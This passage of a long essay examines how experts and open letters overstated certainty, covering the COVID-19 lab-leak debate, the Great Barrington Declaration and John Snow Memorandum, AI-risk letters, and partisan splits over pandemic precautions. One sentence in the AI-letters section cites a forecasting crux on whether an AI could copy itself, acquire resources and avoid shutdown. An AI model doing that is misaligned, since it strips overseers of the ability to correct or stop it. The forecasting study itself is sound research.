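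The emails do not support the stronger charge that Fauci secretly wrote the paper. On 18 November 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked the journal to investigate whether Fauci, Farrar or the former NIH director Francis Collins had helped to write it. Andersen denies any ghostwriting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026). The emails do show that Farrar circulated a draft and asked Andersen to change "unlikely" to "improbable", and that the published acknowledgments left Farrar out. Andersen also recalled Fauci telling him that if he believed the virus came from a laboratory, he should consider publishing that.

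### From "debunked" to "viable"

In February 2020 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas raised the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory, while admitting that he had no evidence for it. The Washington Post said in a headline that he was repeating a conspiracy theory that was "already debunked". Fifteen months later the Post removed the terms "conspiracy theory" and "debunked", explaining that nobody had determined the virus's origin, at the time or since.

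In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that the virus was man-made or manufactured to the list of false claims it removed. It dropped this rule on 26 May. The rule's wording allowed users to suggest that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, but moderators may not always have made that distinction.

Little new evidence about the origin had appeared in those months. In March 2021 a joint team from the WHO and China called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the team had not assessed it thoroughly enough. On 14 May, 18 scientists wrote in Science that accidental release and animal spillover both "remain viable" and asked for a proper investigation. On the day Facebook changed its rule, President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question.

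Baric and the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey both signed the Science letter. Worobey took the laboratory hypothesis seriously, but he went on to lead a 2022 study mapping where the earliest patients lived, which is now among the main evidence that the market was the source.

### What agencies and scientists have concluded since

| When | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | American intelligence agencies | four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favour an animal origin, with low confidence; one favours a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence; three are undecided |
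| June 2023 | American intelligence agencies | four and the Council favour an animal; the FBI and the Energy Department favour a laboratory; the CIA and one other are undecided |
| January 2025 | American intelligence agencies | the CIA moves to a research-related origin, with low confidence; four and the Council still favour an animal |
| March 2025 | German newspapers, on a 2020 estimate by the country's foreign intelligence service | a laboratory origin is 80–95% likely |
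| June 2025 | WHO's advisory group | an animal origin is best supported; nobody can prove or exclude a laboratory accident |

The CIA's shift towards a laboratory origin made headlines but added very little evidence. It was not based on new intelligence, and the Biden administration had requested the review, as Klepper (2025) reports in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*. The CIA made the judgement with low confidence, which in the agencies' usage means that the information behind it is thin or hard to corroborate, and it continued to regard both origins as plausible. In June 2026 the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo recording the change, which it describes in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Counting the agencies on each side cannot settle the matter either, because they draw on much of the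 same information.

In May 2026 a CIA officer, Jim Erdman, testified to the Senate that six of the CIA's seven technical experts had favoured a laboratory leak by March 2023, and that Fauci had steered the agencies towards scientists close to him. The testimony was sworn, but it comes from one official. Hart had earlier published a claim that the CIA bribed analysts to change their minds, and withdrew it after Erdman testified that the agency had not bribed them.

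The German estimate is harder to weigh. When the WHO asked the German government for its material, the government replied that officials were still preparing their report. American agencies also declined to share the data behind their estimates, so outside scientists cannot check the estimates from either country.

The WHO's advisers asked China for staff health records and safety documents from the Wuhan laboratories, and for 508 genetic sequences from early patients, but received none of them. Researchers could study the market but not the laboratories, so published evidence could build up only for an animal origin. This makes that hypothesis's lead in the scientific literature somewhat less impressive, but it is not evidence of a leak. Politics also affected the advisory group. One member objected to evaluating a laboratory incident at all, three asked not to be listed as authors, and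 another resigned. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature in February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated its conclusions.

By then American officials were overclaiming in the opposite direction. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". Tulsi Gabbard, on her last day as intelligence director in June 2026, released documents that she said exposed Fauci's role in funding dangerous research at the Wuhan institute and shaping intelligence findings. Prosecutors charged Fauci's former adviser David Morens with hiding correspondence about coronavirus research, and he agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, according to CBS News' *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme*. Hiding emails is a serious fault in a public official, but Morens's plea does not show where the virus came from.

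Newspapers have not settled on how to describe the virus's origin either. *Former Fauci adviser indicted for allegedly concealing communications related to COVID-19 research*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 28 April 2026, reported that scientists were unsure whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Two days later, the columnist who quoted Daszak told the newspaper's readers that there had never been any evidence for a laboratory origin.

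### Three separate faults

The Lancet signatories were wrong to claim more certainty than the evidence of February 2020 allowed, and to use their standing to make it disreputable to ask whether the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory. This would be true even if scientists one day traced the virus to a raccoon dog farm.

A single outcome is a poor test of whether someone was overconfident. Suppose an expert says she is 99% sure of each of her claims when the evidence justifies only 80% confidence. She will be right about four times in five, and each time her confidence will seem justified. Only the evidence she had when she spoke, or a long record of her claims, can show that she was overconfident.

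When experts use their standing to close a debate, they discourage the people who might find a mistake. Calling an idea a conspiracy theory passes judgement on the people who hold it. Reporters without training in virology had to rely on the experts' word, and young virologists with doubts had to consider how voicing them would affect their careers. The early months also mattered because infected animals, blood samples and witnesses are easiest to find soon after an outbreak. China might have refused to cooperate whatever foreign scientists said, so it is uncertain how much the early dismissal set back the investigation.

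The signatories had serious reasons for speaking out. Rumours of a bioweapon were circulating, Chinese scientists faced abuse, and people of Asian descent in several countries reported harassment. Foreign researchers also needed Chinese colleagues to keep sharing data. An animal origin was the reasonable first hypothesis, because scientists had traced earlier human coronaviruses to animals.

These reasons justify condemning harassment and saying that an animal origin was more likely, but the signatories could have done both without ruling out an accident. Their statement also did not obviously protect people from racism, since much of the early abuse concerned Chinese food and markets. They could have written "Probably from an animal, though we can't exclude an accident." That would have conceded little to the people spreading rumours, and the signatories would have had nothing to withdraw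 in 2021.

### What the reversal did to trust

In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2020, 29% of Americans thought the virus came from a laboratory and 43% thought it came about naturally. In a poll by Politico and Harvard in mid-2021, 52% chose a laboratory leak and 28% chose an infected animal. The questions were worded differently, which may explain some of the change. Neither poll shows whether the reversal made people trust scientists less.

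Critics of the early dismissal say that scientists lost credibility because of it. *How Covid Origin Theories Are Hampering Our Ability To Prevent Next Pandemic*, an article published by NDTV and written by four of the five "Proximal Origin" authors, instead blames speculation about a laboratory leak for undermining trust in science. Both explanations could be true of different people, and polls cannot separate the two effects.

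In the closest experiment to this case, by Batteux and colleagues, a speaker who made confident claims about a vaccine lost more trust after bad news than one who made cautious claims. But their participants learned that the first figure was wrong, whereas the public learned that a question presented as settled was still open. Researchers could measure how that affects trust by showing people an expert dismissal and a later correction, with and without the word "conspiracy".

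### Calling AI extinction refuted or settled

In August 2025 David Sacks of the White House wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that leading companies' models were close in ability, and that none had pulled ahead by rapidly improving itself. This is evidence against one route to catastrophe, a sudden takeoff by a single system. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, half of it from this route, should lower her estimate to about 5% if Sacks persuades her to rule the route out completely. He made the same mistake as those who took evidence against an engineered virus as evidence against any laboratory accident. "Doomer", like "conspiracy theorist", also describes the speaker without addressing the argument.

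A month later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). By "it" they mean a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and they argue the case at length. They have not hidden their beliefs or tried to prevent an argument. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, and other specialists who have studied the question for years reject their conclusion. The title therefore expresses far more certainty than the evidence supports, even if they turn out to be right.

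Each claim will cause problems if new evidence contradicts it. An official who has called the danger refuted will find it harder to ask for emergency powers after an incident worse than the Hugging Face break-in. If researchers find a reliable way to align stronger systems, people who heard that death was certain may dismiss warnings about whatever dangers remain. Undisclosed interests could make either reversal worse, as Daszak's did in the laboratory-leak debate, and many AI experts have shares, grants or rival products.

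Someone who is very confident can still keep the question open by saying what would change their mind. American intelligence officials did this for the origin of the virus in an October 2023 memo, which Hart quotes in *The Lab-Leak Memos*. They wrote that information showing a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would significantly support a laboratory origin. Sacks could have named a test result that would revive his concern about AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares could have named one that would reduce theirs. For AI, the evidence has to be observable before a catastrophe.

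## The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

In October 2020, two groups of scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum less than two weeks apart. The documents gave opposing advice on how people should live until a COVID-19 vaccine arrived, and each gathered thousands of signatures. Governments had to answer this question, whereas they could leave the question of the virus's origin open.

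### Focused protection

Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, on 4 October 2020. The American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank opposed to the "state compulsion" of the pandemic, hosted them. They wrote that lockdowns were lowering childhood vaccination rates, reducing cancer screening, and worsening heart disease and mental health, and that the poor and the young suffered most.

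The Great Barrington Declaration predicted that every population would eventually reach herd immunity, with or without a vaccine. It therefore proposed that people at low risk live normally and gain immunity through infection while society protected people at high risk, an approach it called focused protection. Nursing homes would use staff who had already had the virus and would test often. Retired people would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. Schools, restaurants and sport would reopen.

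The plan relied on the steep rise in the risk of death with age. Kulldorff and his co-authors correctly said that the risk was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young. The economist Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds, 0.4% of 55-year-olds and 15% of 85-year-olds.

But the plan's death toll depended on how well the shielding worked. Suppose a country has 48 million people at low risk and 12 million at high risk, and the virus kills 0.1% of infected people in the first group and 5% in the second. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, herd immunity requires about 60% of the population, or 36 million people, to become immune.

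| Share of high-risk people who catch the virus | Deaths by the time 36 million people have had it |
|---|---|
| none | 36,000 |
| 10% | 95,000 |
| 30% | 212,000 |
| 60% (no shielding) | 389,000 |

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya gave no estimate of how many high-risk people would catch the virus. They wrote that health professionals could draw up a detailed list of measures, including some for multigenerational households, but did not describe any for those households.

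### The Memorandum's objections

Alwan, Burgess and colleagues replied to the Great Barrington Declaration in mid-October with *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*, a letter to The Lancet. They called herd immunity by infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". The letter soon became better known as the John Snow Memorandum, after the Victorian doctor who traced cholera to a water pump, and the Global Sepsis Alliance reprinted it in support.

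The John Snow Memorandum questioned whether an uncontrolled outbreak could be confined to one part of society. A student who catches the virus at a party, for example, may pass it to a grandmother at home. The memorandum said that up to 30% of people in some regions were vulnerable, and that isolating so many for months was practically impossible and highly unethical. It added that nobody knew how long immunity lasted. If immunity faded, epidemics would recur and vulnerable people would remain at risk indefinitely.

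Their remaining objection was that hospitals would be overwhelmed. In the example above, 36 million infections spread evenly over six months would mean 200,000 a day. If one in a hundred needed a hospital bed, that would be 2,000 admissions a day, not counting high-risk patients. Infections come in waves, so the peak would be much higher. Hospitals in Britain, a slightly larger country, were under severe strain in January 2021 at about 4,500 admissions a day.

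Alwan and colleagues did not want indefinite lockdowns either. They accepted short-term restrictions to bring infections down far enough for testing and contact tracing to work, as in New Zealand, Japan and Vietnam. Pimenta, a former intensive care doctor who signed the memorandum, called lockdowns a last resort.

### How the signatures were gathered

Anyone could sign the Declaration on its website as a "concerned citizen", a medical practitioner or a scientist. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reported almost 6,300 practitioners and scientists within two days. Sky News soon found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among them. In April 2021, John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, found that the site had published the names of only 443 scientists. By that November, the site's own count was about 811,000 citizens, 44,500 practitioners and 15,000 scientists.

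The Memorandum had fewer supporters than the Declaration. John Snow Memo (2020), a page from its campaign, reports more than 7,000 in the first month, but Ioannidis found only 3,600 names listed the following spring.

Science-Based Medicine, a blog that campaigns against quackery, compared the Declaration's list of signatories with a 1940s cigarette advertisement claiming that 113,597 doctors preferred its brand, and called the technique the "magnified minority". The Memorandum's list has the same weakness. Ioannidis used a database of about 8 million researchers with at least five papers. The Declaration's scientists would equal about 0.2% of that number and the Memorandum's 7,000 signatories less than 0.1%, so neither list shows what most researchers thought.

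### "A quick and devastating published take down"

On 5 October the three authors met the American health secretary, Alex Azar, and Scott Atlas, a White House adviser on the pandemic. A week later, White House officials cited the Declaration approvingly in a call with reporters.

On 8 October Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, wrote to Fauci about the "three fringe epidemiologists" who had met the secretary. He said there needed to be "a quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. The emails became public in December 2021. In his defence, Collins asked for a published rebuttal, which is how scientists are supposed to argue. But he ran the agency that funds much of America's medical research, and he called the scientists fringe without any count of who agreed with them. In 2023 he admitted that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life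 and "zero value" to the disruption their measures caused.

Social media companies also intervened. Facebook flagged at least one post about the Declaration as possible misinformation, and PolitiFact then checked it. In 2021 YouTube removed a video of the Declaration's three authors talking with Florida's governor, and documents released in 2022 showed that Twitter had stopped Bhattacharya's posts from trending. The Declaration still spread widely. *John Ioannidis vs. the “science Kardashian” and critics of the Great Barrington* (Orac, 2022) quotes a response to Ioannidis that counted more than 700,000 Facebook shares of the Declaration's web address, about 70 times as many as for the Memorandum's.

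In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH, a post Collins had held. His appointment shows that the Declaration's politics had prevailed in Washington, but it is little evidence of whether the Declaration's epidemiology was right.

### Counting citations

Three days before the Declaration appeared, Ioannidis (2020) argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that the number of signatories should not settle scientific truth. He refused to sign the Declaration, as Respectful Insolence (2024), a blog very critical of him, concedes. In 2022 he nevertheless compared the signatories' credentials to test the common view that the Declaration's supporters were a fringe.

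In *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories*, Ioannidis compared the original signatories of the two texts. Similar shares were in roughly the most-cited 2% of their fields, with 21 of the Declaration's 47 signatories (45%) and 15 of the Memorandum's 34 (44%). The Memorandum's signatories were far more prominent on Twitter, where their median following was 31,600, while most of the Declaration's signatories had no account. Ioannidis suggested that this visibility had made the Memorandum look like the dominant view.

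Ioannidis also scored signatories on the "Kardashian index", which divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number predicted from their citations. For a scientist with 10,000 citations, the predicted number is about 825, so one with 50,000 followers scores about 61. The surgeon David Gorski, writing as Orac, objected that the index's inventor had meant it as satire and that Twitter was one of the smaller platforms. Ioannidis had acknowledged that Twitter's growth had made the index out of date.

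His study is fair evidence that eminent scientists signed both texts, but poor evidence about expert opinion, because the organisers had chosen whom to invite. Citation counts also don't measure expertise in epidemics. Some of the Declaration's highly cited signatories worked in geography, philosophy or meteorology, and only the Memorandum had highly cited signatories in virology or respiratory medicine.

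### What happened next

The Great Barrington Declaration said that keeping restrictions until a vaccine arrived would do irreparable damage. The geographer Mike Hulme, who co-signed it, wrote in *COVID-19* that a vaccine would come too late to prevent the worst harm. The John Snow Memorandum correctly predicted that vaccines would arrive within months. Pfizer announced its trial result on 9 November 2020, and by mid-February 2021 Britain had offered a first dose to everyone over 70.

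This timing made delay very valuable. If a vaccine cuts an infected high-risk person's chance of death from 5% to 0.5%, then 54,000 fewer people die for every 1.2 million high-risk people who catch the virus after vaccination instead of before. Nobody could be sure in early October that a vaccine would work. But the Declaration said its plan did not depend on one, so it gave no weight to a prospect that should have changed the plan.

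Later evidence also supported the doubts about shielding and immunity. Researchers at Swansea University compared people the Welsh government had told to shield with the rest of the population, and found no clear sign that those told to shield caught the virus less often. Many of them had to keep visiting hospitals, so the comparison may understate the benefit of shielding. Reinfections became common with Omicron, but protection against severe illness lasted much longer, so infection gave more protection than the Memorandum's readers might have expected.

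The best evidence for the Declaration's side is Sweden, which kept schools open for younger children and relied more on advice than on orders. Its excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, was among the lowest in Europe for 2020 to 2022, and on some estimates it was below Norway's. Sweden shows that a rich country could avoid the strictest lockdowns without an exceptional death toll over three years.

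Critics reply that Sweden's COVID-19 death rate in 2020 was about ten times Norway's, and that a Swedish commission that year found the country had failed to protect older people in care homes. Sweden banned care home visits for six months and limited public gatherings to eight people in November 2020, so it never tried the Declaration's plan. The commission's finding is a particular problem for focused protection, which depended on shielding those residents.

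The Memorandum made a better case against the Declaration than for its own alternative. Its supporters can point to New Zealand, which kept the virus out until most people were vaccinated, with almost no excess mortality over the same period. But New Zealand closed its border early, and by October 2020 no large European country had few enough infections to copy it.

### What rival lists do to an audience

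Newspaper readers in October 2020 could see that professors from famous universities had signed both texts. To choose between them, readers needed to know how many high-risk people would catch the virus under each plan, and neither text gave an estimate. Both also mixed facts with values. Whether shielding works is a factual question, but how many weeks of schooling to give up to postpone one death is a question of values, like the worth of the June 2020 marches.

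In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, told participants how many experts were on each side of various questions. Some participants saw only these numbers, while others also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which nearly all the experts agreed from questions on which they were split.

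Telling people about a real consensus among doctors can make them more likely to get vaccinated. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 Czech doctors in early 2021 and found that about 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. In a randomised experiment with 2,101 people, those who learned the true figure were about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference lasted at least nine months.

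Bartoš could correct people's guesses about doctors' views because he had asked the doctors. Alwan and colleagues put "consensus" in their title without counting how many specialists agreed, so readers had to take their word for it, though they may well have been right about most of them.

### The AI letters

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. The organisers kept it short so that people who found such fears hard to voice could sign. That July the BCS, a British professional body for computing, published a counter-statement calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, and like the first statement, it gave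 no probability for the risk.

In October 2025, a broader group that included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe, according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025). The group did not say how anyone would measure that consensus.

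In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), the organisers verified signatories' employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, although the letter was presented as coming from employees.

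Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed this letter within a day or so. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people who don't build models, and employees who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree with the letter. Still, the low percentages are a reason not to treat it as the industry's view.

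Mowshowitz praised the letter for its deliberate ambiguity, which let people with very different fears sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball signed although he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Nate Soares complained that the opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", was a mild way to describe the views of experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at anywhere from 2% to over 90%. He said engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once.

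Opponents of the letter mostly argued about something other than the pace of AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued the same day that preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger, though his own chief scientist had signed the letter. Four days earlier, 235 companies had signed a different letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI later signed that letter too. A company can consistently support both letters, since one concerns who may use a model and the other how fast new models arrive. Someone who saw only that AI companies were issuing rival letters could easily miss this.

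| Text | Size of the danger | Cost of what it proposes | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Barrington Declaration | risk by age, but no expected deaths | no estimate of deaths from letting the virus spread | no mention of opposing experts |
| John Snow Memorandum | more deadly than flu, but no expected deaths | harm from lockdowns, without a figure | the opposing view is a "fallacy" |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | none | none | none |
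| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | "a real risk" | none | signatories' personal comments, but no opponents |

### A better format

Each detail added to an open letter loses signatures, because everyone who signs must accept the wording. Organisers could avoid this by keeping the common text short and asking each signatory to fill in a form. The form would ask for the probability of a defined event by a set date, what the signatory would give up to prevent it, any financial interest, and a finding that would change their mind. Readers would then see the spread of opinion as well as the number of names. *Pacing the Frontier* already carries 76 personal comments, so adding a number to each would have been easy.

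The form would still leave out people who refuse to sign, so someone also has to survey the whole profession. Katja Grace and colleagues did this for AI in late 2023, writing to researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Among the 2,778 who answered, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of control was 5%. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and the survey predates the break-ins of 2026, but it is better evidence of expert opinion than any of the letters.

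In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for several weeks to explore why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much, but together they looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

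## How COVID-19 precautions became partisan

People who can't judge between rival experts can still find out which side their own politicians are on. In the United States, this made little difference at first. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2020 survey in which 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By that autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher.

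### From cue to badge

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that supporters use to form their own view. Cues matter most on new and difficult issues, where people depend on the news for nearly everything they know. According to *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020), people follow cues as a shortcut when they have little information and to reaffirm their loyalty to a party.

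The shortcut alone can make people's beliefs diverge, even if they reason well. Suppose two neighbours both think there is a 50% chance that a new virus is serious, and the president says there is little to worry about. One neighbour trusts him and thinks he would say this 20% of the time if the virus were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't, so her estimate falls to 20%. The other thinks the president would say it 80% of the time either way, so his estimate stays at 50%, 30 points above hers.

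Party loyalty then makes the gap harder to close. Once masks divide the parties, strangers can infer something about people's politics from whether they wear one. People also want new evidence to support their side, which can affect how they interpret it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization* treats protecting one's group identity as one of the motives. When cases rise in a town with a mask rule, for example, a resident who supports the rule may conclude that the town needs it, while one who opposes it may conclude that it has failed.

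Neither American party is inherently more cautious about disease. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) notes that under President Obama, Republicans were more worried about Ebola than Democrats.

### What Americans did in 2020

Politicians divided over COVID-19 before the public did. *Elusive consensus* (Green, Edgerton and colleagues, 2020) studied tweets about the virus by members of Congress. It measured polarisation by how well a computer program could tell an author's party from a tweet's text and date alone. Democrats tweeted about the virus more often and emphasised threats to health and workers, while Republicans emphasised China and business. Polarisation peaked in mid-February, when few Americans had changed their routines.

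Gadarian and colleagues surveyed 3,000 adults on 20–23 March. After adjusting for age, income, education, home state and other characteristics, they found that Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to avoid contact with other people, 12 points more likely to avoid gatherings and 9 points more likely to wash their hands more often. Most of these gaps were larger than those between college graduates and people with only a high school diploma. But 77% of all respondents were avoiding gatherings, so most Republicans were too. Respondents reported their own behavior, and some Democrats may have exaggerated their caution to fit their party's image.

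*Polarization and public health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other places in each county. It compared counties where Donald Trump won about 41% of the 2016 vote with counties where he won about 81%, adjusting for state policy, local cases and deaths, population density, weather and the local economy. The more Republican counties had 11.5% more visits in the week of 6 April 2020 and 15.2% more in the week of 11 May. There was no such gap between these counties in 2019.

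The gap was smaller than these percentages suggest. For every 100 visits Americans made in late January, they made only 36 in the week of 6 April. The partisan gap was 11.5% of those 36, or about 4 visits, compared with a total fall of 64. In the first weeks, Americans in both kinds of county stayed at home more than ever before, and party explained a small part of the variation.

Allcott and colleagues also asked 2,000 people in early April to predict how many new cases the country would confirm that month. Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 on average and strong Republicans about 174,000. Some participants could win up to $100 for an accurate answer. Such prizes often narrow the gap when people are answering out of party loyalty, but this one didn't, so both groups seem to have believed their predictions. Both greatly underestimated the true number, which was more than 800,000.

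The partisan gap grew over the following months. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020) describes a study in which Joshua Clinton and colleagues surveyed more than a million adults. Republicans began to worry less in April while Democrats' worry held steady, and by September Republicans were taking part in nearly twice as many social activities a day as Democrats. Republicans barely cut back on going out when local infections, hospital admissions or deaths rose. The gap was widest among people who followed the news most, so ignorance can't explain it, though keen followers of the news may have been more partisan to start with. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) found that the difference lasted until February 2021, even among people at higher risk of dying.

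These surveys don't prove that politicians caused the division. The best evidence comes from three studies that Allcott and colleagues cite. In those studies, people who were exposed, largely by chance, to news that played down the virus kept less distance from others.

### Masks, vaccines and deaths

If people can use a precaution to show party loyalty, party should matter more for precautions that are easy and visible to others, such as wearing a mask, than for those that are hard and that few people see, such as staying away from others. Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis (2026), in *When can individual partisanship be tempered?*, tested this with a Gallup panel of 54,216 adults, most of whom answered several times between March 2020 and September 2021.

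The vaccines, which most adults could get by April 2021, made isolating and wearing masks less necessary. The party gap in isolating fell from about 26 points in March 2021 to about 13 in April, and by September it had returned to its March 2020 level of about 6, mainly because Democrats stopped isolating. The gap in mask-wearing grew from 17 points at the start to at least 42 in August 2021. Democrats who got vaccinated became about 10 points more likely to wear a mask, while Republicans became about 7 points less likely. Canes-Wrone and colleagues point out that vaccinated Democrats were also going out more, which gave them a medical reason to wear masks. That could explain some of the rise, but not why Republicans became less likely to wear them.

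The division over vaccines caused the most deaths. In a 2023 study, Jacob Wallace and two Yale colleagues matched deaths in Ohio and Florida to voter registration records. They estimated how many people in each party would have died in a normal year, given their ages and counties, and counted the deaths above that number. Until the end of April 2021, the parties' excess death rates were about the same. From May, when every adult could get a vaccine, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates. The study had no data on whether each person had been vaccinated, so the link to vaccines is an inference, but the timing supports it.

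Following the leader can't fully explain the partisan divide over vaccines, because a leader can help give a precaution its political meaning and then be unable to change it. Trump's government had paid to speed up the vaccines and he was proud of them, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed.

### Countries where the parties agreed

Canada in early 2020 is the best-known comparison. Merkley and colleagues collected 33,142 tweets sent by members of its parliament since January and read the 1,260 about COVID-19. Members of all three main national parties urged distancing and handwashing in similar proportions, and none called the danger exaggerated. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians on 2–6 April, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they kept their distance, after adjustment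 for ideology and demographics.

Ideology did matter a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistently left-wing Canadians rated the seriousness of the virus at 0.87 and consistently right-wing ones at 0.71. So attitudes can differ modestly without any cue from party leaders. Agreement among leaders seems to keep the gap small, although Canada differs from the United States in other ways and the survey covers less than a week. The leaders' agreement did not last, and by early 2022 some Conservative politicians were openly supporting the truckers who blockaded Ottawa over vaccine rules.

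Coman, Lilleker and Gregor draw on studies of 17 countries in *Risk Communication during COVID-19 and National and Global Lessons Learned*. They name Trump and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro as the leaders who most clearly made the virus political, by contradicting their own health experts. In many other countries, opposition parties criticised the government's strategy without making the virus a partisan issue.

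Distrust of politicians alone can have a similar effect. *Political orientation and adherence to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Barbieri and Bonini, 2021) used phone data from Italy and found that people distanced less in provinces that leaned towards the extreme right. It also found that people in provinces with many protest votes virtually ignored distancing orders.

American governors also had some choice. In late March 2020, Democrats were about 25 points less likely than Republicans to approve of a Republican governor's response. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that in states where a Republican governor restricted gatherings, approval rose by 19 points among Democrats and did not fall among Republicans. They found no similar gain from stay-at-home orders, and their approval data end on 2 April, before the parties had fully settled into opposing positions.

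### Ten experiments on who should speak

Baxter-King and colleagues ran ten survey experiments with 85,191 American respondents between October 2020 and December 2022, working with doctors and health officials who wanted to know which messages to use. In the first, they asked people how likely they were to take a safe, free vaccine, and told some of them that a named person or group had endorsed it. Endorsements by politicians did so poorly that the researchers switched to testing official guidance and plain information.

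| Message | When, and who answered | Average change in percentage points | Party pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020, everyone | −9.2 | down among Democrats, up among strong Republicans |
| Fauci endorses a vaccine | October 2020, everyone | +5.5 | similar |
| Biden endorses the vaccines | spring 2021, unvaccinated | −9.7 | down in both parties |
| Obama endorses the vaccines | spring 2021, unvaccinated | −10.9 | down in both parties |
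| CDC advises masks only for the unvaccinated | June 2021, everyone | +6.0 | similar |
| CDC advises masks for everyone | September 2021, everyone | +1.5 | similar |
| A doctor explains how contagious Delta is | September 2021, unvaccinated | no clear change | similar |
| Warning of a winter surge, with the case for boosters | autumn 2022, vaccinated but not boosted | +8.3 | similar |

In the mask experiments, people chose between masks for everyone, masks for nobody and masks only for the unvaccinated. Half of them saw the words "Following CDC recommendations" before the option that matched the agency's advice at the time. In both experiments, those words increased support for that option by about the same amount in both parties, even though the CDC had reversed its advice between the two. The researchers could rule out a party difference larger than 5 points each time.

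The backlash came from naming politicians, not from naming a source as such, and the reasons may have differed between Trump's endorsement and Biden's and Obama's. The October 2020 question described a vaccine approved on a fast track within weeks, shortly before an election. A Democrat who read that Trump endorsed it could reasonably have suspected that he was rushing it for votes. Adding Fauci's endorsement to Trump's cancelled both the average loss and the division. The fall after Biden's and Obama's endorsements surprised the researchers because it happened among unvaccinated Democrats too. They suggest that these Democrats were only weakly attached to the party, or that any endorsement made them wonder what was wrong with the vaccine.

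The effect of Fauci's endorsement did not last. By spring 2021, after Trump had turned on him, the estimated effect was slightly negative, though it could have been zero. An expert can come to be seen as partisan without joining a party, but nobody can say how much of this change was due to Trump. The people answering were also different by then, since most of those willing to take the vaccine already had.

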